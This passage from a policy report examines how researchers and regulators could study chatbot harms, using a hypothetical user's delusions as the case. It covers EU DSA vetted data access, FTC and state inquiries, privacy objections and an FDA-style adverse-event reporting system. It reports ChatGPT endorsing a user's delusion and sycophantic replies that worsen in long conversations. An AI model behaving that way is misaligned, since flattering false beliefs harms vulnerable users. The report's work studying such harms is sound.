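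ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). If M. had used Claude or Replika, researchers could not have relied on the designation.

### How a researcher applies

Article 40 of the DSA creates three kinds of access (EU DisinfoLab, 2025). The Commission and the national regulator can demand data to check whether a company complies with the act. Vetted researchers can receive non-public data. A wider group of researchers can collect public data, which is of little use for studying private chats.

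To become a vetted researcher, M.'s researcher would have to belong to a research organisation, usually a university. Some civil society groups also qualify, but a freelance journalist wouldn't. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide for applicants, explains that researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and that disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough. They must also name their funders, request only the data they need, protect it, and publish their results free of charge.

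The research has to concern a systemic risk in the EU. The DSA lists several kinds, including the spread of illegal content, threats to elections, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Scholars are still trying to define the concept, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. A study of whether ChatGPT made M. ill would almost certainly be too narrow, but a study of how often ChatGPT endorses delusions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards reduce this, would have a much better chance. Researchers don't have to prove beforehand that the risk exists, because one purpose of the access is to detect risks.

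The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The home regulator gives only an initial opinion, and Coimisiún na Meán decides. One application covers both the researcher's status and the data for one project. If Coimisiún na Meán approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data.

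| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application and send the request | Irish regulator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | OpenAI | 15 days |
| Decide whether to change it | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Mediation, if OpenAI asks and the regulator agrees | Both, with an independent mediator | About 65 working days, including time to choose the mediator |

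If every step took the full time allowed, the process would last about eight months, not counting extensions or court cases. A researcher who applied in January 2027 might not receive data until that autumn.

OpenAI could ask for changes only if it doesn't have access to the data, for example because a user has deleted a chat, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It would also have to propose another way of giving access, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, allows commercial concerns to justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that a company may have to go to court if it thinks a researcher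 should receive nothing.

The regulator also decides how the data reach the researcher. OpenAI could send files, or the researcher could work in a secure research environment run by OpenAI or a third party. Such an environment must give each researcher a separate login, record who does what, and have enough computing power for the project. OpenAI must supply codebooks and records of changes to the data, and can't restrict which analysis software researchers use.

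### What happened to early applicants

On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application the following February on five of seven points (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

Some of the failures were avoidable. Both researchers worked full time at universities, but they couldn't prove it to the Irish authority because their documents weren't in one of its official languages. They had also explained too little about their independence, why they needed data for the periods requested, what they would publish, and their security, although their security plans had satisfied research funders before. The researchers now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff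 from the start.

Researchers have submitted far fewer applications than Coimisiún na Meán's survey suggested. In September 2025, 103 researchers told the regulator that they planned a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, and were still assessing them. Researchers may have found the application harder than they expected, or waited to see how others fared.

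At least one group has since gained vetted access. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, was using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That is encouraging for researchers studying AI systems, but search summaries are much less private than M.'s conversations.

### Whole conversations or only searches

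Nobody yet knows whether researchers can obtain ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If ChatGPT searched the web for 40 of its 2,000 replies to M., a narrow reading of the designation would let researchers request data on only those 40. They might see M.'s search for a news story but not the replies in which the chatbot agreed that the staff rota contained secret signals.

OpenAI's public statement supports the narrow reading. A spokesperson said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also based its legal case for designation on the search function, arguing that ChatGPT qualifies when that function is considered separately. The Commission set a precedent when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service.

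The broader reading rests on OpenAI's duty to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one of these, and the Commission claims the power to investigate "any related system" where applicable. The broader reading also makes more practical sense, because a user can switch between searching and chatting in one conversation, and a reply based on a search may depend on everything before it. But the Commission or a court will have to settle the question.

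It is also unclear what counts as "data", because Article 40 doesn't define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as aggregated, anonymised sets of numbers. Coimisiún na Meán takes a broader view and tells applicants they may request any type of data if they meet the conditions. The examples in the detailed rules include individual users' engagement histories and the results of experiments on new features. They don't include chatbot conversations, but they aren't a complete list.

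### How access fits with data protection law

Vetted access doesn't depend on users' consent. When a regulator sends a valid request, the DSA requires the company to share the personal data covered by the request, and the GDPR allows sharing that is required by law. The European Commission's rules also cover sensitive data, such as information about health. M.'s messages could therefore end up in a study that M. had never heard of.

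The researchers need their own legal basis, usually the public interest or a legitimate interest, and an additional one for health data. They must also show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data, for example through a formal data protection impact assessment. Platforms probably have to carry out such an assessment once they have identified systemic risks, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September.

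The hardest question will probably be how much text is necessary. A whole conversation gives the context needed to recognise role-play, but it contains far more about M.'s family and colleagues than an excerpt would. The Irish regulator will have to weigh these considerations for each application, and can consult data protection authorities before deciding.

### What US authorities have asked for

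Under a power known as section 6(b), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it has no case against them, according to Mondaq's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting As Companions*. TeckNexus' *FTC Probe Targets AI Chatbot Companions* reports that the agency used this power in September 2025 to question Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

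The study concerns AI companions, but the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines these broadly enough to include most chatbots that offer emotional support, advice or entertainment. The companies had 45 days to reply, and an official of each company had to swear to the answers. Among other things, the order asked for:

- the number of daily and monthly users, by age group
- how long people spend on the service each day, including the heaviest 5% of users
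- the number of complaints each month, with copies that don't identify the people involved
- how the company looks for harm, for example with automated detection or human reviewers
- all research on links between the chatbot and harm, with its findings
- safety measures the company considered and rejected, and why
- who can access users' data, and whether the company keeps a record of that access

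These answers would fill several gaps in the companies' own publications. The user counts could provide the denominators for calculating rates, and the time figures would show how unusual M.'s six weeks of heavy use were. But complaint counts miss many cases, and the order covers only users in the United States.

The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from its study by early December 2026, so outsiders haven't benefited yet. The agency can report confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form, and it normally has to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. DLA Piper (2025) expects the study to lay the groundwork for possible new policy or enforcement, so its first visible result may be a lawsuit or a proposed rule rather than statistics.

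State attorneys general can demand documents under state consumer protection laws. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general demanded documents from Meta and Character.AI while investigating whether they had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental health tools. That December, attorneys general from dozens of states wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to allow outside audits but couldn't compel them to by letter. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026.

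State investigators mainly look for evidence that a company broke the law, and the documents they collect often stay confidential unless the state sues or settles. Investigators may find an internal warning or a striking conversation, but they are less likely to estimate how common a harm is.

### Objections to access

The most serious objection is that a state could use chatbot logs to watch its citizens. People tell chatbots about illegal drugs, their immigration status and their political views, and a power created to study mental health could later serve other purposes. CDT Europe (2023), a digital rights group, supported access for researchers but wanted an independent body to guard against government overreach. Under the final rules, regulators can consult independent experts but make the decisions themselves.

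Vetted access reduces this danger because the authorities don't need to hold the conversations. Coimisiún na Meán states that neither it nor the Commission will store the data for researchers, who can use it only for the approved project. Regulators' power to demand data is a greater concern. An authority checking a company's safeguards rarely needs to know who wrote a message, so it should ask for counts and samples without names. It should leave criminal investigations to the police and courts.

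Leaks are a risk even when everyone has good intentions, because each new copy of a transcript can be stolen. Researchers can avoid making copies by sending their analysis to the company to run or by reading a small sample in a secure environment. Logs of researchers' activity can deter misuse and help trace it, but they can't stop someone from remembering a name. Tech Policy Press questions whether regulators have strong enough grounds to reject applications that pose a security risk.

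Some people may stop asking a chatbot for help if they think a researcher could read their messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If news of researcher access led 1% of them to keep silent, 12,000 people a week would do so. Whether this would harm them depends on how well the chatbot responds and whether they would talk to someone else, which nobody has measured. Most ChatGPT users in the survey by Tran and colleagues considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but that doesn't show how many would change what they write if researchers had access.

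OpenAI's contractors already read some chats, so a few vetted researchers would only slightly increase the number of people reading them. Companies should still tell users plainly that approved researchers may see a small sample of chats with names removed. Regulators could ask for a survey of users before and after the first project to see whether people had become more guarded.

Companies cite trade secrets as well as privacy as reasons to limit access. In *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023), the technology industry group CCIA argued that access must respect intellectual property and the freedom to run a business. This concern is reasonable, because disclosing a chatbot's hidden instructions and detection rules could help competitors or people trying to get around its safeguards. But researchers can study these in confidence, so companies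 have a stronger case for restricting what researchers copy and publish than for denying them access.

Strict protections also make the results harder to check. Vetted researchers can't show the data to a scientific journal's reviewers, and they must apply again to reuse it for another project. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such research may need new forms of peer review. As a simpler first step, the company could keep a list of the sampled messages so that a second vetted team could apply to analyse the same ones.

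Tiered access offers the best compromise. Most questions about how often something happens can be answered with counts alone. Researchers need to read some text to check the counts, but a few hundred short extracts are often enough. Complete chat histories with hospital records should normally come from people like M. who have agreed to donate them.

### A request about conversations like M.'s

Suppose M.'s researchers want to know whether ChatGPT endorses delusions more often late in a long conversation than early on. The question concerns users' mental well-being, and the answer could show whether OpenAI's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The *DelusionEval* tests suggest that they do, but those tests used only conversations chosen for being harmful.

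For this, the researchers need only one early and one late reply from each long conversation they sample, not M.'s transcript or anyone's complete history. If ChatGPT endorsed delusions in 20% of early replies and 30% of late ones (invented figures), they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 300 conversations.

They would have to look at more than 300 conversations, because automated detection makes mistakes. If only 40% of the conversations flagged for delusions contained one, they would need to screen about 750 to find 300. If they read two replies from each, along with the 20 messages before each reply, they would read 31,500 messages. That is about 8% of the number in the Stanford study of 19 users, and no user would contribute more than 42.

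| Part of the request | What the researchers ask for | Safeguard or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | A random 750 with over 200 messages and a flag for possible delusions, from different adult accounts in the EU | Nobody's full history is included |
| Text | One reply from messages 21 to 60 and one from after message 200, each with the 20 messages before it | Enough context to recognise most role-play |
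| Other details | Model version, month, and whether memory was on | No names, account numbers, exact dates or towns |
| Totals | The number of conversations that met the criteria, and of all long conversations | Shows what the sample represents, without any text |
| Access | Three named researchers, in a secure environment, for six months | No copying or internet access, and a log of every session |
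| Coding | Two people code each reply without knowing whether it came early or late | Expectations can't influence the result |
| Publication | Percentages and the codebook, with no quotations and no group smaller than ten people | Readers can't search for a user's words |
| Danger | A researcher who sees a current threat to life gives the extract's code to OpenAI | Only OpenAI can find the user |
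| Paperwork | Proof of employment in English or Irish, funding details, an impact assessment, and a security commitment from the university | Covers points on which earlier applicants failed |

OpenAI should remove names from the extracts before the researchers see them. The researchers, not OpenAI, should specify how to draw the random sample.

This design would miss some of what happened to M., whose 4,000 messages were spread over 61 conversations. Following users across conversations would fit M.'s case better, but OpenAI would then have to link each person's chats, which would reveal much more about them and make re-identification easier. It would be sensible to ask the smaller question first and request linked conversations only if the answer suggested they were needed.

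If access covers only searches, the researchers could limit the sample to replies for which ChatGPT searched the web. They would learn whether those replies endorsed delusions, but the result might not apply to the other replies in the conversation, because web pages can contradict a false belief or appear to support it. The researchers could also ask OpenAI for its own tests of how its safeguards perform in long conversations. Those tests would contain no users' messages if the company had used invented ones.

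## Running an adverse-event reporting system for chatbots

Vetted researchers have to say what they are looking for before they get any data. Medicine can also find harms that nobody is looking for yet, because anyone who suspects that a product hurt someone can send in a short report, and a regulator searches the reports for patterns. One report about M. would prove little, but if 40 psychiatrists in different cities each reported a similar patient, and most of those patients had used the same chatbot in the same two months, somebody should investigate.

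Adverse-event reporting depends on people reporting events before they are sure of the cause. The US rule on drugs, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, therefore covers any adverse event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related".

### How the US systems work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate databases for drugs (FAERS), medical devices (MAUDE) and vaccines (VAERS). It runs VAERS with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

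In March 2026 the FDA began moving its reports to a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Until then, it had processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to operate. AEMS replaced FAERS immediately and also displays VAERS reports. MAUDE was due to follow by the end of May, though The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used it in July. Reporting requirements did not change for devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), or for vaccines, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

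| | Drugs | Medical devices | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, packers and distributors | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and nursing homes | Manufacturers and healthcare providers |
| What they must report | Every adverse event they learn of | Deaths and serious injuries; companies also report malfunctions | Manufacturers report every event they learn of; providers report those on an official list |
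| Who else may report | Patients, relatives, clinicians and lawyers | Patients and clinicians | Anyone |

If a patient or doctor reports an adverse event to a drug's manufacturer, the manufacturer must pass the report on to the FDA.

A drug company must report an event within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" includes death, a hospital admission and lasting disability, so M.'s illness would count. "Unexpected" means that the drug's label doesn't list the event. The company must investigate these cases, send any new information within another 15 days, and keep a record of failed attempts to learn more. It includes other events in reports that it files every quarter for three years and then every year.

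Device manufacturers have 30 days to report an adverse event, or five working days if the event calls for urgent action to protect the public (FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*). Hospitals have 10 working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, if they know who it is (LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*).

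A valid drug report generally needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. "Identifiable" means there is evidence of a particular real person, so "a 34-year-old nurse" would qualify but a post saying that chatbots are driving people mad would not. Reports on dietary supplements have a similar list of five elements. The FDA told supplement companies it did not intend to act against those that tried hard and still couldn't obtain all five, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Issues AER Guidance* (2009). It also encouraged them to attach hospital discharge summaries, autopsy reports and laboratory results.

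A full drug report has fields for much more, including the dose, the patient's history, other medicines, the lot number, and whether the event stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. These fields are empty in many reports. Ha and colleagues found that only 6,228 of 1,484,350 FAERS cases from 2024 (0.4%) had evidence that the event returned when the patient restarted the drug.

Companies replace each patient's name with a code before filing. The FDA can't release the names or locations of patients, clinicians or hospitals. The public version of VAERS also leaves out names, birth dates and addresses, according to the CDC.

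The rules also separate reporting from blame. A drug company that files a report can still deny that its drug caused the event. A VAERS report doesn't start a claim for compensation, which people have to file elsewhere (CDC's *Submitting a Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Report*).

### Finding a pattern in the reports

The reports don't show how many people used a product without harm, so analysts can't calculate a rate from them. They can check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares that share with the share for other products:

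PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The figures below are invented.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 60 | b = 140 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 90 | d = 810 | 900 |

- Share for chatbot A: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Share for the others: 90 ÷ 900 = 10%
- PRR: 30% ÷ 10% = 3

By a common rule of thumb, a PRR of at least 2 is a signal if there are three or more reports and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. *COVID-19 Vaccine-Associated Transient Global Amnesia* uses a related measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is the ratio of a ÷ b to c ÷ d. Here it would be about 3.9.

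A PRR of 3 does not mean that chatbot A's users are three times as likely to develop delusions. If the company fixed a billing fault and other complaints fell from 140 to 40, the PRR would double to 6 even if the number of delusion reports stayed the same.

The ratio can also hide a real harm, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose chatbot B joins the comparison group with 1,000 reports, 300 of them about delusions. The share for the other chatbots rises to 390 ÷ 1,900, or about 21%, and chatbot A's PRR falls to 1.5. Chatbot A is no safer than before, but it no longer stands out because chatbot B has the same problem.

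Masking affected US monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), the vaccine researcher Helen Petousis-Harris explains that reports about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines came to dominate the database. Analysts were therefore largely comparing the two vaccines with each other. The medical journal *The BMJ* alleges that US officials knew of the problem and suppressed experts' warnings.

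*Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a rare nerve disorder, shows a similar effect. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine had a reporting odds ratio of 1.66 but met only some of the study's four criteria for a signal, even though other monitoring had found a higher risk.

Masking would probably be worse for chatbots, because ChatGPT has so many users and several products share the same faults. Analysts should also compare each chatbot with its own earlier versions and with other kinds of products, such as search engines.

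### Missing, repeated and prompted reports

Most harms never become reports, partly because reporting takes time. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (October 2026) described a US proposal to pay doctors for the time they spend filing VAERS reports. Underreporting would not change the PRR if people reported the same share of harms, say, one in 20, for every product and type of harm. But reporting is rarely that even, because people report severe harms more often than mild ones.

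Duplicate reports cause the opposite error, and the FDA warns that its data contain many of them. M., the sister, a psychiatrist and a lawyer could each report M.'s illness, so that one case is counted as four. Staff can't merge these reports if every name is missing, so a system that protects people's identities still has to store the names somewhere.

Publicity can prompt a surge of reports. Respectful Insolence's *The BMJ publishes another biased investigation that promotes antivax narratives* (2023), a blog post by a critic of the journal, points out that the US government had never advertised VAERS as heavily as it did during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. In the invented example, a news story that prompted 100 more people to report delusions linked to chatbot A would raise its PRR from 3 to 5.3. To make this effect detectable, the form should ask for the date of the harm as well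 as record the date of the report. If most of the new reports describe harm from months before the story, the story probably explains the surge.

### A success and a misuse

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a side effect of the COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA method that Petousis-Harris describes failed to flag it, but other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems identified it during 2021.

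After the reports raised the question, larger studies could measure the risk because they also counted the number of people vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article, cites a Korean study of 3.7 million adolescents who received 8.1 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. The study found 184 confirmed cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation, or about 5 per 100,000 adolescents. Twenty cases were severe, and nobody died.

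The misuse came in November 2025, when Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 of 96 children whose deaths were reported to VAERS. The memo gave no clinical evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) noted that outsiders would know more about the conclusion only when its sources and methods became public.

FDA scientists had assessed the same 96 deaths with the WHO-UMC scale, which M.'s researchers could also use. They rated none as certain, 2 as probable, 5 as possible, 62 as unlikely and 27 as unassessable. If the vaccine caused all the probable and possible cases, the total would be 7. The true number could still be higher, because the scientists could not assess 27 of the deaths and others may never have been reported to VAERS. They did not say that 10 children had died from vaccination, but they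 took the risk seriously enough to recommend the FDA's strongest type of warning on the label.

People could easily make the same mistake with a chatbot database, for example by turning the Human Line Project's almost 450 stories into the headline "450 people harmed by AI." Whoever runs the database should publish the ratings alongside the total, including the number of cases that nobody could assess.

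### What carries over to chatbots

The medical reporting system's low threshold for reporting, follow-up and protection from blame would all work for chatbots, but other parts of the system depend on things that chatbots lack.

Investigators can trace a bad batch of a drug by its lot number. Chatbots have no equivalent, and a company can change its chatbot without telling users. The best substitute is the exact time of each message, which the company can match to the version running at that moment. This works only if the company keeps a version history and shares it with investigators.

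Nobody prescribes a chatbot, either. A doctor who prescribes a drug records when and why the patient started it, and often sees the patient again. M. started using the chatbot without telling any professional, so the earliest report might come from the sister.

Chatbots have no official label that lists known harms. If a rule required fast reports of "unexpected" events, companies would have no list to check events against, so at first they would have to report every serious event quickly.

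Exposure is hard to count even in medicine. Manufacturers distributed more than 138 million doses in the US of the vaccines covered by the child-death review, but according to the review, this was not a true denominator. A chatbot reporting system should require companies to supply monthly totals of accounts and messages for each version.

Chatbots do have one major advantage. Patients may forget which pills they took, but a transcript records what the chatbot wrote and when.

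Staff would need to read some reports carefully. In week five, M. might have reported that the chatbot was being held prisoner, and a clerk could have filed the report as a technical complaint. People could also use a chatbot to write hundreds of convincing false reports, so staff should confirm that a real person is behind each serious case before counting it.

### A draft report for M.

The sister files this invented report after M. has recovered and agreed to it.

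| What the form asks | Entry for M. | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | A random code, repeated on every follow-up | The code |
| Who is reporting | M.'s sister, with her name and phone number | "Relative" |
| Who was affected | M.'s name and date of birth, stored separately and used only to find duplicates and contact M. | "Aged 30 to 39" |
| Product | ChatGPT, personal account, mostly the phone app | The same |
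| Account | M.'s account email, for finding company-held logs | Nothing |
| Model and settings | Two model names from the export; memory on | The same, after the company confirms the versions |
| Use | 4,000 messages over six weeks, with dates | "One to two months, heavy use" |
| What happened | Delusions about a staff rota, then a hospital admission | "Delusions; hospital admission" |
| First known symptom | Wrote about secret signals in week four | "Within two months of starting heavy use" |
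| What the chatbot did | Agreed that the rota contained signals; three replies quoted | "Endorsed a delusion" |
| Other possible causes | Night shifts, lost sleep; no drug test | "Sleep loss; no drug test" |
| Health history | Depression; no known psychosis | Nothing |
| After stopping | Improved over three weeks on an antipsychotic | "Improved with treatment" |
| Evidence available | Full export with a hash; discharge summary | "Transcript and medical record" |
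| Reports elsewhere | The sister's post, with a link | Nothing |
| Follow-up | M. agrees to a call | Nothing |

The form has no field for M.'s occupation, although the description of the delusion includes a clue to it. Staff can ask about it later if the night shifts become important.

AEMS publishes reports in real time, but a chatbot database should not. A colleague who knew when M. stopped coming to work could look for a new record that week. Publishing cases in quarterly batches and withholding unusual combinations of details would make M.'s record harder to find.

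The sister shouldn't attach the transcript to her first report. A description and a few quotations are enough to open a case. Staff would ask for the transcript if the event was serious, as M.'s hospital admission was, or if several similar reports formed a signal. M. would then have to agree separately to sharing it. Staff should first request the messages from the days around the first symptom, and request the rest only if they can't assess the case without it. The transcript would stay in a secure research environment and never enter the public database.

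With M.'s permission, staff would send the account email to OpenAI on the day the report arrived, so that the company could stop any scheduled deletion of the chat logs. OpenAI would keep the logs and share them with no one until M. or a court decided what should happen to them.

### What exists already

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices but have no comparable rule for chatbots. Existing collections of chatbot incidents depend on volunteers and news coverage.

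The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Its editors group articles about the same event under one incident number, which solves the problem of overlapping coverage that affected the study of 71 news articles. Reiter considers the database much larger than the Human Line Project's collection but less carefully edited. He adds that few people know about either, so their coverage is very uneven.

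The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically classifies news stories. In one entry, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits*, the software turned an article covering several users and lawsuits into a single "incident". The resulting entry stated that chatbots had "directly caused" significant harm, partly on the basis of lawsuits that only alleged it. The monitor can show when the press pays attention to chatbots, but it isn't suitable for counting victims. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views.

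The Human Line Project comes closest to a medical reporting system because it collects accounts directly from users and relatives. It could be more useful if it asked both groups the same questions about earlier illness.

The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a common vocabulary. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated" with using a digital system. Like the drug rule, this definition doesn't assume that the system caused the outcome. It also covers emotional dependence and social withdrawal, which the term "AI psychosis" leaves out. The preprint proposes classifying each event by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. The sister could describe most of these, but trained assessors should judge the mechanism, because if she had to choose one on the form, readers might later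 mistake her guess for a finding.

The Stanford-led team that coded the 19 users' logs has called for secure repositories of transcripts that include borderline cases. One such case would be a person who believed a chatbot's grand claims for a week, then showed them to a friend and stopped. If a repository held only disasters, researchers couldn't use it to learn what helped people stop in time.

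Some members of that team also wrote Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, which recommends that companies report their safety protocols and performance test results. These reports would show how a company prepares for a crisis, but not what happened to individual users.

### What the law requires

Several laws already require AI companies to report something, but none does for chatbots what the drug rule does for drugs.

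| Law | What companies must report | Would it cover M.? |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | From July 2027, the yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and how the company handles suicidal thoughts | No |
| California's law on the most advanced AI models (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar large-scale safety incidents | No |
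| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health | Possibly, if M. lived in the EU |
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Only if the chatbot counted as a medical device |

SB 243, as California passed it in 2025, requires companies to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, not how many users were harmed. If a company's total doubled, its users might be in greater distress, its chatbot might have become better at detecting distress, or it might have twice as many users. M., who had delusions but never mentioned suicide, would not be counted. The report must leave out personal information, which protects users but means nobody can follow up on a case.

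SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hundred separate suicides would not meet that definition, even if the same chatbot fault had contributed to all of them.

The EU rule can apply to a single death. But it covers only incidents that the AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a company may decide that it doesn't have to report a death because the user was already ill. A drug company can't withhold a report for that reason.

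More state laws are coming. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counted 16 chatbot bills that governors had signed by the end of July. It found that most state proposals include some reporting by companies, such as annual reports on safety measures and adverse incidents. It also warns that long lists of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots from these laws, and that state attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce them.

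Virginia's JCOTS suggests that companies report adverse incidents to state health agencies and send them an annual report on user complaints. It also suggests collecting data on crises from local mental health services. These data would be especially valuable because they don't depend on what a company chooses to count.

### Voluntary, mandatory or independent

A voluntary system is quick to start and can win the trust of people who would never write to a chatbot company. But it can't make a company preserve logs, identify a model version or reveal how many people used that version. Its reports would still be subject to selection bias.

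A mandatory system can obtain all of this, but only if the law sets the right trigger for filing a report. Suppose OpenAI had to file one every time its software flagged possible psychosis or mania. At its 2025 estimate of about 560,000 users a week, the company would file about 29 million reports a year, almost five times as many as the FDA received for everything it regulates. Many would be false alarms, and each would expose a user who had not complained. If the law instead required reports only when the company believed it had caused harm, the company would file very few.

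A better trigger, based on the drug rule, would require a company to pass on every serious complaint that contained the four minimum elements, whether or not the company accepted blame. The company would report only totals for the software's flags.

An independent body should receive these reports along with those from users, relatives and clinicians. It could be a public health agency or a university centre with legal powers, but its funding shouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill. A company running the system alone would decide which complaints were serious, while a charity on its own couldn't require companies to cooperate.

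Staff would be the main expense. BMJ Group's *Investigation raises concerns that the system is not operating as intended* said in 2023 that VAERS was failing to meet its own standards. Reports had overwhelmed the system early in the vaccination campaign, even according to a blog post that criticised the investigation.

Language models could help sort reports. In the study by Ha and colleagues, the best setup chose the same causality category as the experts for about 80% of drug-event pairs. It did badly on "possible", the category M.'s case falls into, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model could therefore check for duplicates and missing dates, but clinicians should still judge the serious cases.

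The body should start with a few hospitals that ask every psychiatric patient about chatbots on admission. Opening the form to the public at the same time would bring in cases that never reach a hospital. The body should publish figures for the two sets of reports separately, because only the hospitals would know how many people they had asked.
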